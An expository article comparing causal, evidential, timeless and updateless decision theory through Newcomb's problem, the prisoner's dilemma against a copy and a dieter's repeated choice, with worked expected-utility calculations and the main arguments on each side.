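# Causal, evidential, timeless and updateless decision theory when a choice is correlated with its outcome

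## Choices that are evidence about things they do not cause

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will follow from each option. In most decisions, the agent can compare what each act would cause and choose the act with the best prospects. But some choices are also evidence about things they do not cause, such as a forecast someone made yesterday, the move of a second agent who reasons in exactly the same way, or what the same person will do on later evenings. Philosophers have argued since 1969 about whether an agent should take this evidence into account, and causal, evidential, timeless and updateless decision theory are four answers to that question.

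### Three stories

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes. One is clear and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Before the agent arrived, a predictor with an excellent record forecast the choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected one-boxing and left it empty if she expected two-boxing. The agent knows all of this, including that the contents will not change.

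| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Versions of the story differ in how accurate the predictor is. In *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright 2008), she is right 90 percent of the time. In *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010), the agent has watched her play a thousand games without a mistake. In Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, she scanned the agent's brain the night before, which explains her accuracy without any influence backwards in time. The predictor can be imperfect, as long as her forecasts match people's choices closely enough for the choice to be informative.

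In the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example from game theory, two players who cannot communicate each decide whether to cooperate or defect, and each cares only about their own payoff. Here the other player is a copy of the agent, with the same way of thinking and the same information. The table lists the agent's payoff first.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | +1, +1 | −1, +2 |
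| Agent defects | +2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Neither player can affect what the other does, but each has excellent reason to expect the other to make the same choice. The resemblance can be weaker, as in a version by Schwarz where the agent is only 80 percent confident that a similar partner will make the same choice.

*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (David Lewis, 1979) retells this story with Newcomb's boxes. Each prisoner may take a clear box containing $1,000. A prisoner who declines gets nothing in return, but the partner then receives an opaque box containing a million dollars. Each prisoner's million therefore depends on the partner's choice, which plays the same role as the predictor's forecast in Newcomb's problem.

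In the third story, which has no predictor or copy, a dieter passes the same snack shop every evening on the way home and decides whether to go in. One snack barely affects the dieter's weight, but a snack every evening affects it a lot. The evenings are much alike (the same walk, the same hunger, the same case for making an exception), so buying tonight is evidence of buying tomorrow. The dieter also has a present bias, which makes a snack that looked like a bad idea at noon look like a good one at the shop door. This case is based on Zvi Mowshowitz's essay *How I Lost 100 Pounds Using TDT*. Mowshowitz used to stop for garlic knots on his walk home from class, and he gave them up after asking whether he would trade them for the full effect, today, of never having eaten them. He credits the change to seeing that whatever he chose now, he would also choose at other times in the same circumstances.

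| Story | The act | What the act is evidence about | Why the two go together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Taking one box or both | The forecast, and so the contents of the opaque box | The predictor studied the state of mind that later produced the choice |
| Dilemma against a copy | Cooperating or defecting | The copy's move | Both players work through the same reasoning |
| The dieter | Buying a snack tonight | Snacks on later evenings | The same tastes and arguments recur, and tonight's snack may feed a habit |

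Of these cases, only the dieter's is partly causal, because tonight's choice can affect tomorrow's through habit. Even so, tonight's choice may be evidence about next month mostly because it shows what sort of person the dieter is, not because it forms a habit.

A decision is Newcomb-like when the act is evidence about a relevant fact that it does not cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the essential feature as an inferior act's correlation with a good state that it does not promote. A one-boxer would object to "inferior", so the first, neutral wording is safer.

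### Probability, dominance and causation

Utility is a number for how much an agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

EU(act) = sum over states of P(state if act) × U(act and state)

In Schwarz's example, a student is deciding whether to study for an exam. Her utilities are 1 for studying and passing, −8 for studying and failing, 5 for having fun and passing, and −2 for having fun and failing. She thinks she has a 90 percent chance of passing if she studies and a 20 percent chance if she does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and having fun has an expected utility of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

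An act dominates another when it gives a better outcome in every possible state of the world. For the student, having fun dominates studying, since it gives her 5 rather than 1 if she is going to pass and −2 rather than −8 if she is going to fail. Having fun is still the wrong choice, because studying changes which of the two states she is likely to end up in. Dominance is a safe guide only if the states are independent of the act.

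A state can be independent of an act in two senses. It is causally independent if the act has no influence on it, and probabilistically independent if learning of the act would leave its probability unchanged. Passing the exam is not independent of the student's choice in either sense, so nobody defends the student's reasoning. The contents of the opaque box and the copy's move are causally independent of the agent's choice but not probabilistically independent of it. Causal decision theorists require causal independence, evidential decision theorists require probabilistic independence, and each camp thinks the other is repeating a version of the student's mistake.

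The probabilistic test relies on conditional probability. The probability of S given A, written P(S | A), is the probability that both hold divided by the probability that A holds. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have heads on both sides. The probability of heads on the second toss is 3/4 before anyone has tossed the coin, and it rises to 5/6 if the first toss lands heads. It rises because the first toss is evidence that the coin has two heads, although it has no effect on the second toss.

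In Newcomb's problem, the chooser needs the probability of the forecast given the choice, which is easy to confuse with the probability of the choice given the forecast. Schmidtz and Wright credit Isaac Levi with pointing out in 1975 that "the predictor is right 90 percent of the time" can be read in more than one way. In one example with 1,000 players, the predictor expects 100 to one-box, and 90 do. She expects the other 900 to two-box, and 810 do. Each kind of forecast is right 90 percent of the time. Yet 180 people one-box, and only 90 of them find the million, so the probability of a full box given one-boxing is 50 percent. The standard version of the problem specifies the probability of the forecast given the choice.

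When two things are correlated but neither influences the other, they often have a common cause, an earlier factor that produces both. For example, low air pressure lowers a barometer's reading and also brings storms. A causal graph shows such relations with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The graph for this example has one arrow from pressure to the reading and another from pressure to the storm, but none between the reading and the storm.

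An intervention sets one item in the graph from outside, which cuts the arrows that normally lead into it. Pushing the barometer's needle down by hand is an intervention on the reading. It has no effect on the weather, so the low reading it produces is not evidence of a storm, as an observed low reading would normally be.

Newcomb's problem has a similar causal graph. The agent's state of mind yesterday has one arrow to today's choice and another to the forecast, which has an arrow to the contents of the box. Much of the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory is about whether an agent who is still deciding should treat its act as an intervention or as evidence about what is in the box.

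### Where the four theories came from

William Newcomb, a physicist in California, invented his problem in 1960. The philosopher Robert Nozick learned of it through a mutual friend, Martin David Kruskal of Princeton, at what Nozick called "the most consequential party I have attended", according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and then in a 1969 paper, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". The two principles were dominance, which favors taking both boxes, and maximizing expected utility, which favors taking only one if the agent uses conditional probabilities. Nozick found that people split almost evenly, "with large numbers thinking that the opposing half is just being silly". Benford (2010), who had published several papers with Newcomb, recalled him saying he would take just the opaque box, since there was no point in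 fighting a God-like being. Nozick leaned towards taking both, but admitted that his reasons would probably not convince the other half.

In Leonard Savage's theory of expected utility, an agent gives each state of the world one probability, whatever the agent does. Four years before Nozick's paper, Richard Jeffrey let the probability of a state vary with the act. This works well when the act influences the state, as studying for an exam influences the result. Nozick saw that Jeffrey's approach also counts correlations in which the act has no influence on the state.

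Causal decision theory began as a repair that Robert Stalnaker proposed in a 1972 letter to Lewis. He suggested replacing the probability of a state given the act with the probability of the conditional "if I were to do this, that state would obtain." Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the proposal in print in 1978, distinguishing an act's value as news from its efficacy in bringing about what the agent wants.

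- **Causal decision theory (CDT):** choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause.
- **Evidential decision theory (EDT):** choose the act that, taken as news, gives the highest expected utility.

The other two theories came decades later from people thinking about artificial agents, which can readily have copies running the same program. Eliezer Yudkowsky, at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed timeless decision theory online before setting it out at length in 2010. He argued that the usual causal graphs cannot show that two physical processes carry out the same computation, so they treat the outputs as if they could vary separately. To fix this, he added the computation itself to the graph.

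- **Timeless decision theory (TDT):** choose as if setting the output of the computation that one's decision carries out, wherever that computation is run.

Wei Dai (2009) proposed updateless decision theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, before Yudkowsky had published timeless decision theory. Dai wrote that there seemed little hope of Yudkowsky publishing soon, so he built an alternative from ideas on the forum LessWrong and some of his own. He asked the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI that can read its own source code. The algorithm receives an input containing all the AI's memories and sensory data, and must choose an output. It works out how each possible output would change the running of every program it cares about, including in possibilities that its observations seem to rule out. Later statements, such as LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, have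 the agent choose a policy, which is a rule assigning an act to each observation it might make.

- **Updateless decision theory (UDT):** choose the policy that looks best from the probabilities held before any observation, then act on it.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) recasts timeless decision theory (TDT) so that the agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. The result, functional decision theory (FDT), is the published successor to TDT, and its name appears often in the later literature.

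### How people have compared them

People mostly compare these theories by working out what each one recommends in a set of invented cases and asking whether the answer looks right. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT this way. Once people accept the same description of a case, they rarely disagree about what each theory recommends, but they do disagree about which recommendation is right. Nozick warned against trying to settle an unclear case by pointing to a similar one where the answer is clear.

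Another argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers nearly always leave richer than two-boxers. Evidential theorists take this as support for their theory, while causal theorists say it happens because the predictor pays people to be irrational. Yudkowsky also claims that, on a large class of problems, a causal or evidential agent that could rewrite itself would choose to imitate a timeless one.

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper 2020) has FDT compete directly with other theories in a simulated population, and other researchers have trained learning agents on Newcomb-like problems. The results of such comparisons depend heavily on which problems the designer includes.

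Finally, psychologists and philosophers have run experiments and surveys on what people choose. Nozick did this informally when he found that people split evenly. The results cannot show which half is right, but they can show whether people respond to the features that are decisive in the theories, such as the accuracy of the predictor.

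## What causal and evidential decision theory recommend

Under both theories, the agent should maximize expected utility, and both start from the formula in the previous section, which weights each outcome by P(state if act). They differ over what "if" means. In EDT, it marks an ordinary conditional probability:

EU(act) = sum over states of P(state | act) × U(act and state)

In EDT, the agent imagines learning that it will perform the act, revises its other beliefs to fit, and works out how good things then look. In CDT, the agent imagines making the act happen and revises only its beliefs about things the act would affect. *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco, 2023) illustrates the difference with a watch. If someone who doesn't know how rich she is learns that she has a Rolex, the probability that she is rich goes up, since mostly rich people buy them. If she instead imagines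 going out and getting one, the probability goes down, because a Rolex costs a lot.

The simplest way to write the causal formula is to choose states that the act does not influence and use their plain probabilities:

EU(act) = sum over states of P(state) × U(act and state)

"Will pass the exam" is not such a state, because studying affects whether you pass. Causal decision theorists have proposed several ways to find states that qualify, or to do without them.

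### Putting causation into the formula

In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, Gibbard and Harper start from the idea that a person weighing a major decision asks what would happen if they did each act. They therefore replace P(state | act) with the probabilities of the conditionals proposed in Stalnaker's *Letter to David Lewis* (1972). In Newcomb's problem, the choice cannot alter what is in the opaque box, so "if I were to take one box, the million would be there" and "if I were to take both boxes, the million would be there" are both true if the million is already there and both false if it is not. Each conditional is therefore exactly as probable as the million's being in the box.

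English speakers sometimes read such conditionals differently. Suppose a man obsessed with getting eight hours' sleep went to bed at midnight and got up at 8. He can truly say "if I had got up at 6, I would have gone to bed at 10", though getting up does not cause the previous evening's bedtime. On the same reading, a one-boxer could say "if I were to take both boxes, the predictor would have foreseen it". *Two-boxing is irrational* uses the sleeper to make this point, but allows Gibbard and Harper to stipulate the reading they need. The stipulation makes clear which quantity CDT maximizes, but it gives no reason to maximize that quantity.

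Chance causes a different problem, which Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* illustrates with a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. Anyone who takes the bet will lose either $99 or $100. But there may be no fact about how the coin would land if someone took the bet. In that case, "if I took the bet, I would lose $99" and "if I took the bet, I would lose $100" are both false. Both conditionals then have probability zero, so the bet has an expected utility of zero and taking it counts as permissible.

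In 1981, Lewis avoided this problem by putting the causal facts into the states themselves. A dependency hypothesis is a maximally specific claim about how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on its present acts. It can include chances, such as an even chance of losing $99 or $100 if the agent takes the bet. The agent does not know which hypothesis is true, so it averages over them:

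EU(act) = sum over dependency hypotheses K of P(K) × U(act and K)

Suppose the student from the previous section thinks there is a 20 percent chance that she would pass either way, a 70 percent chance that she would pass only if she studied, and a 10 percent chance that she would fail either way. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and having fun has 0.2 × 5 + 0.7 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.6, the same as before. But having fun no longer dominates, because if she would pass only by studying, studying gives her 1 and having fun gives her −2.

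A causal graph makes the disagreement easy to locate. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, use a graph in which a hidden state s influences both the agent's act a and the outcome e. The two theories then give the outcome these probabilities:

EDT: P(e | a) = sum over s of P(e | s, a) × P(s | a)

CDT: P(e | do(a)) = sum over s of P(e | s, a) × P(s)

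Here do(a) means that the agent performs a as an intervention. Only the last term differs, because an evidential agent updates its beliefs about the hidden state based on the act it is considering, while a causal agent keeps the beliefs it already had.

Gallow shows that, given a few technical assumptions, the main causal formulas agree whenever there is a determinate fact about what each act would lead to. They agree in Newcomb's problem and in the copy's dilemma, so the simple formula with P(state) is enough for both.

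### Newcomb's problem

Suppose the predictor is right with probability p whichever act the agent chooses, and utility is proportional to money. EDT then gives:

One-boxing: p × 1,000,000

Two-boxing: (1 − p) × 1,001,000 + p × 1,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p

One-boxing is better when 2,000,000p is greater than 1,001,000, or p exceeds 0.5005. At p = 0.9, the expected payoffs are $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. The predictor has to be only slightly better than a coin toss because the million is so much larger than the thousand. Equivalently, an evidential agent one-boxes if the probability of a full box is more than 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing.

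For CDT, let q be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full:

One-boxing: q × 1,000,000

Two-boxing: q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = 1,000,000q + 1,000

Two-boxing is $1,000 better whatever q is. The predictor's accuracy does not appear in the calculation, although it can affect q. Suppose p is 0.9 and a causal agent starts undecided, so q is 0.5. As the agent becomes 99 percent sure that it will two-box, q falls to 0.108, which makes one-boxing worth $108,000 and two-boxing worth $109,000. The agent now expects to find the box empty, but it has no reason to change its mind because two-boxing is still better.

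### The dilemma against a copy

Now let r be the probability that the copy makes the same choice as the agent, whichever choice that is. With the payoffs in the previous section, EDT gives:

Cooperating: r × 1 + (1 − r) × (−1) = 2r − 1

Defecting: r × 0 + (1 − r) × 2 = 2 − 2r

Cooperating is better when 4r is greater than 3, so an evidential agent cooperates when r exceeds 0.75. With a perfect copy, cooperating is worth 1 and defecting is worth 0.

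For CDT, let c be the probability that the copy cooperates. Cooperating is worth c × 1 + (1 − c) × (−1) = 2c − 1, and defecting is worth c × 2 + (1 − c) × 0 = 2c. Defecting is better by 1 at every value of c, so a causal agent defects even against a perfect copy.

The 0.75 threshold depends on the payoffs. In a version from Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, two prisoners each get five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets eight years. With an 80 percent chance that both make the same choice, an evidential agent expects four years from confessing and 2.4 years from staying silent. The agent prefers to stay silent whenever that chance exceeds two thirds.

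### Why Lewis thought the two problems were one

Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that these calculations are similar because the two problems have the same structure. Like each of his prisoners, the agent in Newcomb's problem chooses whether to take an extra thousand, since the agent gets the contents of the opaque box either way. The only difference is that the agent's million depends on a prediction, while a prisoner's depends on the other prisoner's choice.

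Lewis removes this difference in steps. The prediction does not have to come before the choice, as long as the agent cannot affect it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on some process that could have been used to make one. An ideal process would be to make a replica of the agent, put it in the same situation and see whether it takes the thousand. The replica can be rough, since EDT and CDT disagree even when the process is barely better than chance. The most readily available rough replica of a prisoner is another person in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner.

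Lewis also gives a general formula for the threshold. If the act that CDT favors always adds the same small prize, and a separate large prize depends on the prediction or the partner, an evidential agent gives up the small prize when accuracy exceeds (1 + small prize ÷ large prize) ÷ 2. Accuracy is the average of the probabilities of a match given each act.

| Problem | Small prize | Large prize | Threshold |
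|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000 for taking the clear box | $1,000,000 if the predictor expected one-boxing | 0.5005 |
| Dilemma against a copy | 1 for defecting | 2 if the copy cooperates | 0.75 |

Not every prisoner's dilemma fits this pattern neatly. In Schwarz's version, confessing saves one year if the partner is silent and three if the partner confesses, so there is no single small prize. Sobel (1991) argues in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas* that only some prisoner's dilemmas are two Newcomb problems side by side. Lewis accepts that the theories agree when the players are too unlike each other, but he would still call the case a version of Newcomb's problem.

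Lewis's argument is most useful as a check on consistency. Someone who one-boxes but defects against a replica of themselves that is as reliable as the predictor must explain the relevant difference. Lewis himself favored taking the thousand in both cases. He also thought the link between the two problems answered people who dismiss Newcomb's problem as too strange to learn from, because prisoner's dilemmas are common in real life.

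### The case for two-boxing

The main argument for CDT combines dominance with the fact that the agent cannot change the past. The million is either in the box or not, and in both cases the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Similarly, the copy either cooperates or defects, and in both cases the agent does better by defecting. This reasoning holds however reliable the predictor or the copy is. Even if the predictor is certain to be right, a one-boxer who gets $1,000,000 could have had $1,001,000 by taking both boxes.

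Schwarz gives another version of the argument, which goes back to Nozick. Suppose a friend has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice would get the agent more money. She will signal to take both boxes whether the opaque box is full or empty. The agent therefore knows her advice without seeing the signal, and it seems odd to ignore advice from someone who knows everything relevant and wants the agent to do well.

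An evidential agent should pay to avoid seeing what is in the opaque box. Once she has seen the contents, her choice is no longer evidence about them, so she takes both boxes. A good predictor would have foreseen this, so her decision to look is evidence that the box is empty. With p = 0.9, looking is worth about $101,000 to her and not looking is worth $900,000, so she would gain by paying $500 to keep the box closed. Causal theorists regard this as a serious defect, because free information should not make a rational agent worse off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nielsen showed in 2024 that only CDT respects the value of information.

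Evidential theorists reply that the dominance argument depends on how one draws the table. The states can also be "the forecast is right" and "the forecast is wrong":

| | Forecast is right | Forecast is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither act dominates in this table. The states have probabilities p and 1 − p whichever act the agent chooses, so weighting the payoffs by these probabilities gives EDT's figures again. A causal theorist will object to this table because the forecast is already made, so the agent's choice affects whether it is right. An evidential theorist will object to the original table because the choice is evidence about its states. In each table, the states are independent of the choice in one theory's sense but not the other's, so dominance cannot decide between the theories.

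The friend's signal is harder for a defender of EDT to explain away, because it does not depend on a choice of table. The best reply is probably that she gives everyone the same advice, and that most people who would follow it find an empty box. But their boxes are empty because of what the predictor did yesterday, and a causal theorist will say that the agent cannot change that now.

### The case for one-boxing

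The argument for EDT is that an agent should choose the act it expects to go best, given everything it believes. An agent facing a predictor with p = 0.9 believes that it will probably be a millionaire if it takes one box and probably won't be if it takes both. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis traces the dispute to two kinds of conditional. One-boxers find "If I take one box, I will be a millionaire" persuasive, while two-boxers care about what would happen if they took one box or both.

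A more formal argument for EDT starts from Jeffrey's theory of utility, in which how much an agent wants something to be true is the average of how much it wants each specific way it could be true, weighted by how likely each way is if the thing is true. For an act, this average is EDT's expected utility. Schwarz points out that a causal theorist who accepts Jeffrey's theory must therefore say that rational agents sometimes choose an act they find less desirable than another available one. EDT also doesn't need an account of what causation is, which philosophers have found very hard to give.

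Causal theorists answer that desirability, as evidential theory calculates it, measures how glad the agent would be to learn that it was going to perform the act. One-boxing is good news because it indicates that the million is in the box, but it does not cause the million to be there. The same formula can advise against a harmless pleasure because it is a sign of disease, as in the smoking lesion problem. Causal theorists also argue that one-boxers end up richer because two-boxers never had a full box to choose from.

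In the copy's dilemma, some philosophers think the non-causal link between the two players is strong enough to act on. Leslie (1991) imagines an exact double in the other half of the universe. If Leslie throws a stone, the double must throw one too, or he would not be a double. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" the double's throw, and says it is as good as real causation for ensuring that something gets done. A causal theorist can agree that the two throws go together and still deny that Leslie's throw affects the double's target. But the objection that the agent "can't do anything about" the other player seems less decisive here than when a forecast has already been made, because the double's throw need not be in the past.

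CDT gives weight to being a one-boxer if the predictor has not yet made her forecast. An agent that could reliably commit to one-boxing beforehand would affect what the predictor puts in the box, and with p = 0.9 the commitment would be worth about $900,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that a causal theorist can therefore recommend becoming disposed to one-box and still hold that one-boxing is irrational when the time comes. These positions are consistent because the agent can affect the forecast only before it is made, though critics may find the combination uncomfortable.

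### Where the probabilities come from

The thresholds assume that p and r are probabilities given each act, which a good overall record does not establish. Fusco quotes Stalnaker's first reaction to Newcomb's problem, that nearly everyone would obviously take both boxes, so a predictor could be right 90 percent of the time by always predicting two-boxing. Such a predictor always leaves the opaque box empty. An evidential agent who knows this expects nothing from one-boxing and $1,000 from two-boxing, so EDT, like CDT, recommends two-boxing. The predictor is always right about two-boxers and always wrong about one-boxers, so her average accuracy in Lewis's formula is 50 percent.

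The same thing can happen in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Suppose 90 percent of people defect, and two strangers choose independently of each other. EDT recommends defecting, even though the two will make the same choice 82 percent of the time, because each has a 10 percent chance of cooperating whatever the other does. Cooperating is therefore worth −0.8 and defecting 0.2.

Schmidt-Petri argues that two players who both want to maximize their payoffs will behave alike because the game is symmetric, with no need for a supernatural predictor. That is a good reason to expect their choices to match, but it may not give an evidential agent a reason to cooperate. Cooperating is evidence that the other player will cooperate if both would reach the same answer, whatever it was. But if they match only because both are sure to defect, an agent that cooperates learns mostly that it is unusual, and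 little about what the other player will do.

Everitt and colleagues think that problems with Newcomb's structure are fairly common, since spouses, employers and parents often predict people's behavior better than chance. A small advantage over chance is enough if the stakes are high. But these predictors usually react to what people do. If an employer will notice careless work next week, or a partner in a prisoner's dilemma can retaliate in the next round, the agent's choice has effects that CDT counts too. A correlation measured in everyday life may therefore be partly causal, and the two theories disagree only about whether to count the part that isn't.

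An agent's knowledge of itself can weaken the evidence further. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, discusses Ellery Eells's argument that whatever allows a predictor to forecast a rational person's choice must work through that person's beliefs and desires. If the agent already knows its beliefs and desires, they may screen off the correlation, so that the probability of a full box is the same given either act. An evidential agent then takes both boxes, however good the predictor's record with other people. Huttegger defends a version of this argument but thinks the two theories can still conflict when the agent expects not to be fully effective in carrying out its decisions.

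### What a calculation can settle

Lewis worked out the threshold above which EDT favors one-boxing, and he still thought it rational to take both boxes however reliable the predictor was. These positions are consistent, because the calculation shows only what follows from EDT, which he rejects. Calculations can also reveal consequences that a theory's supporters had not noticed, such as paying to avoid free information or defecting against a perfect copy. Someone who finds such a consequence absurd has a reason to doubt the theory, but that reason depends on their judgment about the case. A supporter who does not share that judgment can accept the consequence. Concluding that one-boxing is right because EDT recommends it at p = 0.9 requires assuming that an agent should evaluate its own choice as evidence, which causal theorists deny.

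## What timeless and updateless decision theory recommend

When a causal agent imagines taking one box, it changes its own act and holds the forecast fixed. An agent using timeless decision theory (TDT) instead imagines a different result for the computation that produces its act. A predictor or a copy may have run the same computation elsewhere. If the predictor made her forecast by working through the agent's reasoning, her forecast would have been different if that reasoning had ended differently.

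Yudkowsky and Soares explain this with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both compute 6288 + 1048 and show 7336, although neither affects the other. If we imagine the sum coming out differently, we should imagine both displays changing, because both depend on the same arithmetic. But if both calculators happen to be pink, imagining one of them green is no reason to imagine the other green, because their colors aren't connected. Similarly, when an agent following TDT imagines choosing differently, it imagines that a good forecast of its choice would change too, but not something that is merely statistically correlated with the choice.

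### Setting the output of a computation

To apply TDT, an agent starts with the causal graph it would use for CDT and takes four more steps:

1. Add a node for the output of the computation that the agent is now carrying out.
2. Draw arrows from this node to the agent's own act, to the act of any copy, and to any forecast that depends on the same output.
3. For each available act, set the node to that act and work out what changes downstream, leaving everything else as it was.
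4. Choose the act with the highest expected utility.

As a formula:

EU(act) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome | do(output = act)) × U(outcome)

CDT has do(act) in place of do(output = act), so the two theories differ only in where the agent intervenes.

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a guide to TDT and related theories, sketches the graph for Newcomb's problem. The agent's state of mind at 7 a.m. has an arrow to the output of its computation, which has one arrow to the forecast and another to the decision at 8 a.m. If the agent intervenes on the decision, the forecast stays the same. If it intervenes on the output, both change. With a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time, TDT gives:

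One-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

Two-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

TDT therefore recommends one-boxing. EDT gives the same expected payoffs, but it counts any correlation between the agent's act and the contents of the box, whereas TDT counts only what depends on the agent's computation. So TDT, unlike simple versions of EDT, recommends chewing gum when a gene causes both the chewing and a disease. TDT also recommends two-boxing against a predictor who always forecasts two-boxing, because the forecast would be the same whatever the agent's computation produced.

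An agent that follows TDT and knows it will be nearly certain that it will one-box, and so nearly certain that the box is full. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that it still doesn't take both boxes, since it expects a full box only because it expects its computation to end in one-boxing. To imagine taking both, it has to imagine the computation ending differently, and in that case the predictor would probably have left the box empty. The agent lets the forecast vary with the choice it imagines, but does not believe that its choice sends a signal into the past.

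In the dilemma against an exact copy, the new node has an arrow to each player's move. Setting it to "cooperate" makes both players cooperate and gives the agent 1, while setting it to "defect" makes both defect and gives the agent 0, so the agent cooperates. It cooperates only for its own payoff, and would defect against a stranger whose choice was unrelated to its computation.

The other player need not be an exact copy. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe an opponent who makes the same move as the agent 80 percent of the time and the opposite move otherwise. In their graph, the opponent's move has arrows coming from the agent's algorithm and from a random variable. With the payoffs used here, cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 and defecting has one of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so the agent still cooperates.

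### Choosing a whole policy in advance

Updateless decision theory (UDT) shares TDT's idea that the agent should choose as if setting the output of its computation everywhere. It adds that the agent should not revise its probabilities before choosing. The procedure is:

1. List the policies, each of which assigns an act to every observation the agent might make.
2. Work out what would happen under each policy in every possible world, including worlds that the agent's observations have since ruled out.
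3. Weight the results by the probabilities the agent held before observing anything, and pick the best policy.
4. Do whatever that policy assigns to the actual observation.

EU(policy) = sum over possible worlds of P(world) × U(policy in that world)

An updateless agent still responds to what it sees. If it notices rain, it takes an umbrella, because the best policy assigns "take an umbrella" to rain. But it does not use the observation to change the weights in the sum. In most decisions this makes no difference, since the best policy usually assigns to each observation the act that looks best after updating on it. It can make a difference when an outcome depends on what the agent would do in a situation other than the one it is in.

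In Dai's first version of UDT, the agent looked for the best output for the input it had received, rather than comparing whole policies. Suppose someone makes two copies of an agent, tells one that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2, and asks each to answer A or B. Each copy gets $10 if their answers differ and nothing if they match. The best answer for copy 1 depends on what the same program answers when told "2". If copy 1 thinks A and B are equally likely there, each of its own answers has an expected value of $5. Copy 2 faces the same tie, and if the program breaks ties alphabetically, both copies answer A and get nothing.

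The later version of UDT avoids this by comparing four policies:

| Answer if told "1" | Answer if told "2" | Payoff to each copy |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two policies are tied for best, but the tie is harmless because both copies run the same program on the same list of policies. They therefore pick the same policy, and each gives the answer that policy assigns to its number.

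Functional decision theory (FDT), the successor to TDT, has a separate node for the function's output on each possible observation. Yudkowsky and Soares write that FDT differs from CDT in two ways. An FDT agent intervenes on the output of its decision function rather than on its physical act, and when it observes something, it changes which node it intervenes on instead of conditioning on the observation. Their main equation picks one act for the observation the agent has made. In a footnote, they say they prefer a form that picks whole policies, which gives different results in some problems with several agents.

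### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Now suppose that both boxes are transparent, so the agent can see whether the million is there before choosing. The predictor put it there only if she expected the agent to leave the thousand behind on seeing both boxes full. She is right 99 percent of the time. There are four policies:

| If the million is there | If it is not | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
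| Take one box | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one box | Take one box | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one box | $10,010 |

Under the best policy, the agent gets the million 99 percent of the time and the thousand otherwise, for an expected payoff of 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010. An agent that always takes both boxes finds the million only when the predictor is wrong, so its expected payoff is 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000.

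UDT and FDT therefore recommend taking only the million, even when the agent can see it in the box, whereas CDT and EDT recommend taking the thousand as well. Once the agent can see the contents, its choice is no longer evidence about them, even for an evidential agent, and taking both is worth $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000. Since the predictor can foresee this, causal and evidential agents nearly always find the box empty. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that both kinds of agent would accept a binding commitment to one-box if offered one beforehand. An updateless agent one-boxes without needing the commitment, because it acts as it would have committed to act.

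One objection is that someone who can see the million already knows which case they are in. The calculation that favors one-boxing depends mostly on how the predictor would have responded to each policy, but the predictor has already responded. Defenders of UDT reply that an agent willing to reason this way in front of a full box would probably have found it empty. Both points are correct, but the objection is about which act gets the most from the boxes as they are, while the reply is about which policy does best overall. Critics have strengthened the objection with cases called Bomb and Procreation, in which following the best policy leaves the agent much worse off than losing $1,000 would.

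An agent that sees a forecast can try to falsify it, so the problem must specify what the predictor forecasts. Suppose she forecasts the agent's actual choice and fills the box if and only if she expects the agent to take one box. An agent could then make her forecast wrong every time by taking one box if the box is empty and both if it is full. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by having her forecast what the agent would do on seeing a full box. Her forecast is then about the agent's policy, and an agent that sees an empty box cannot falsify it by taking one box.

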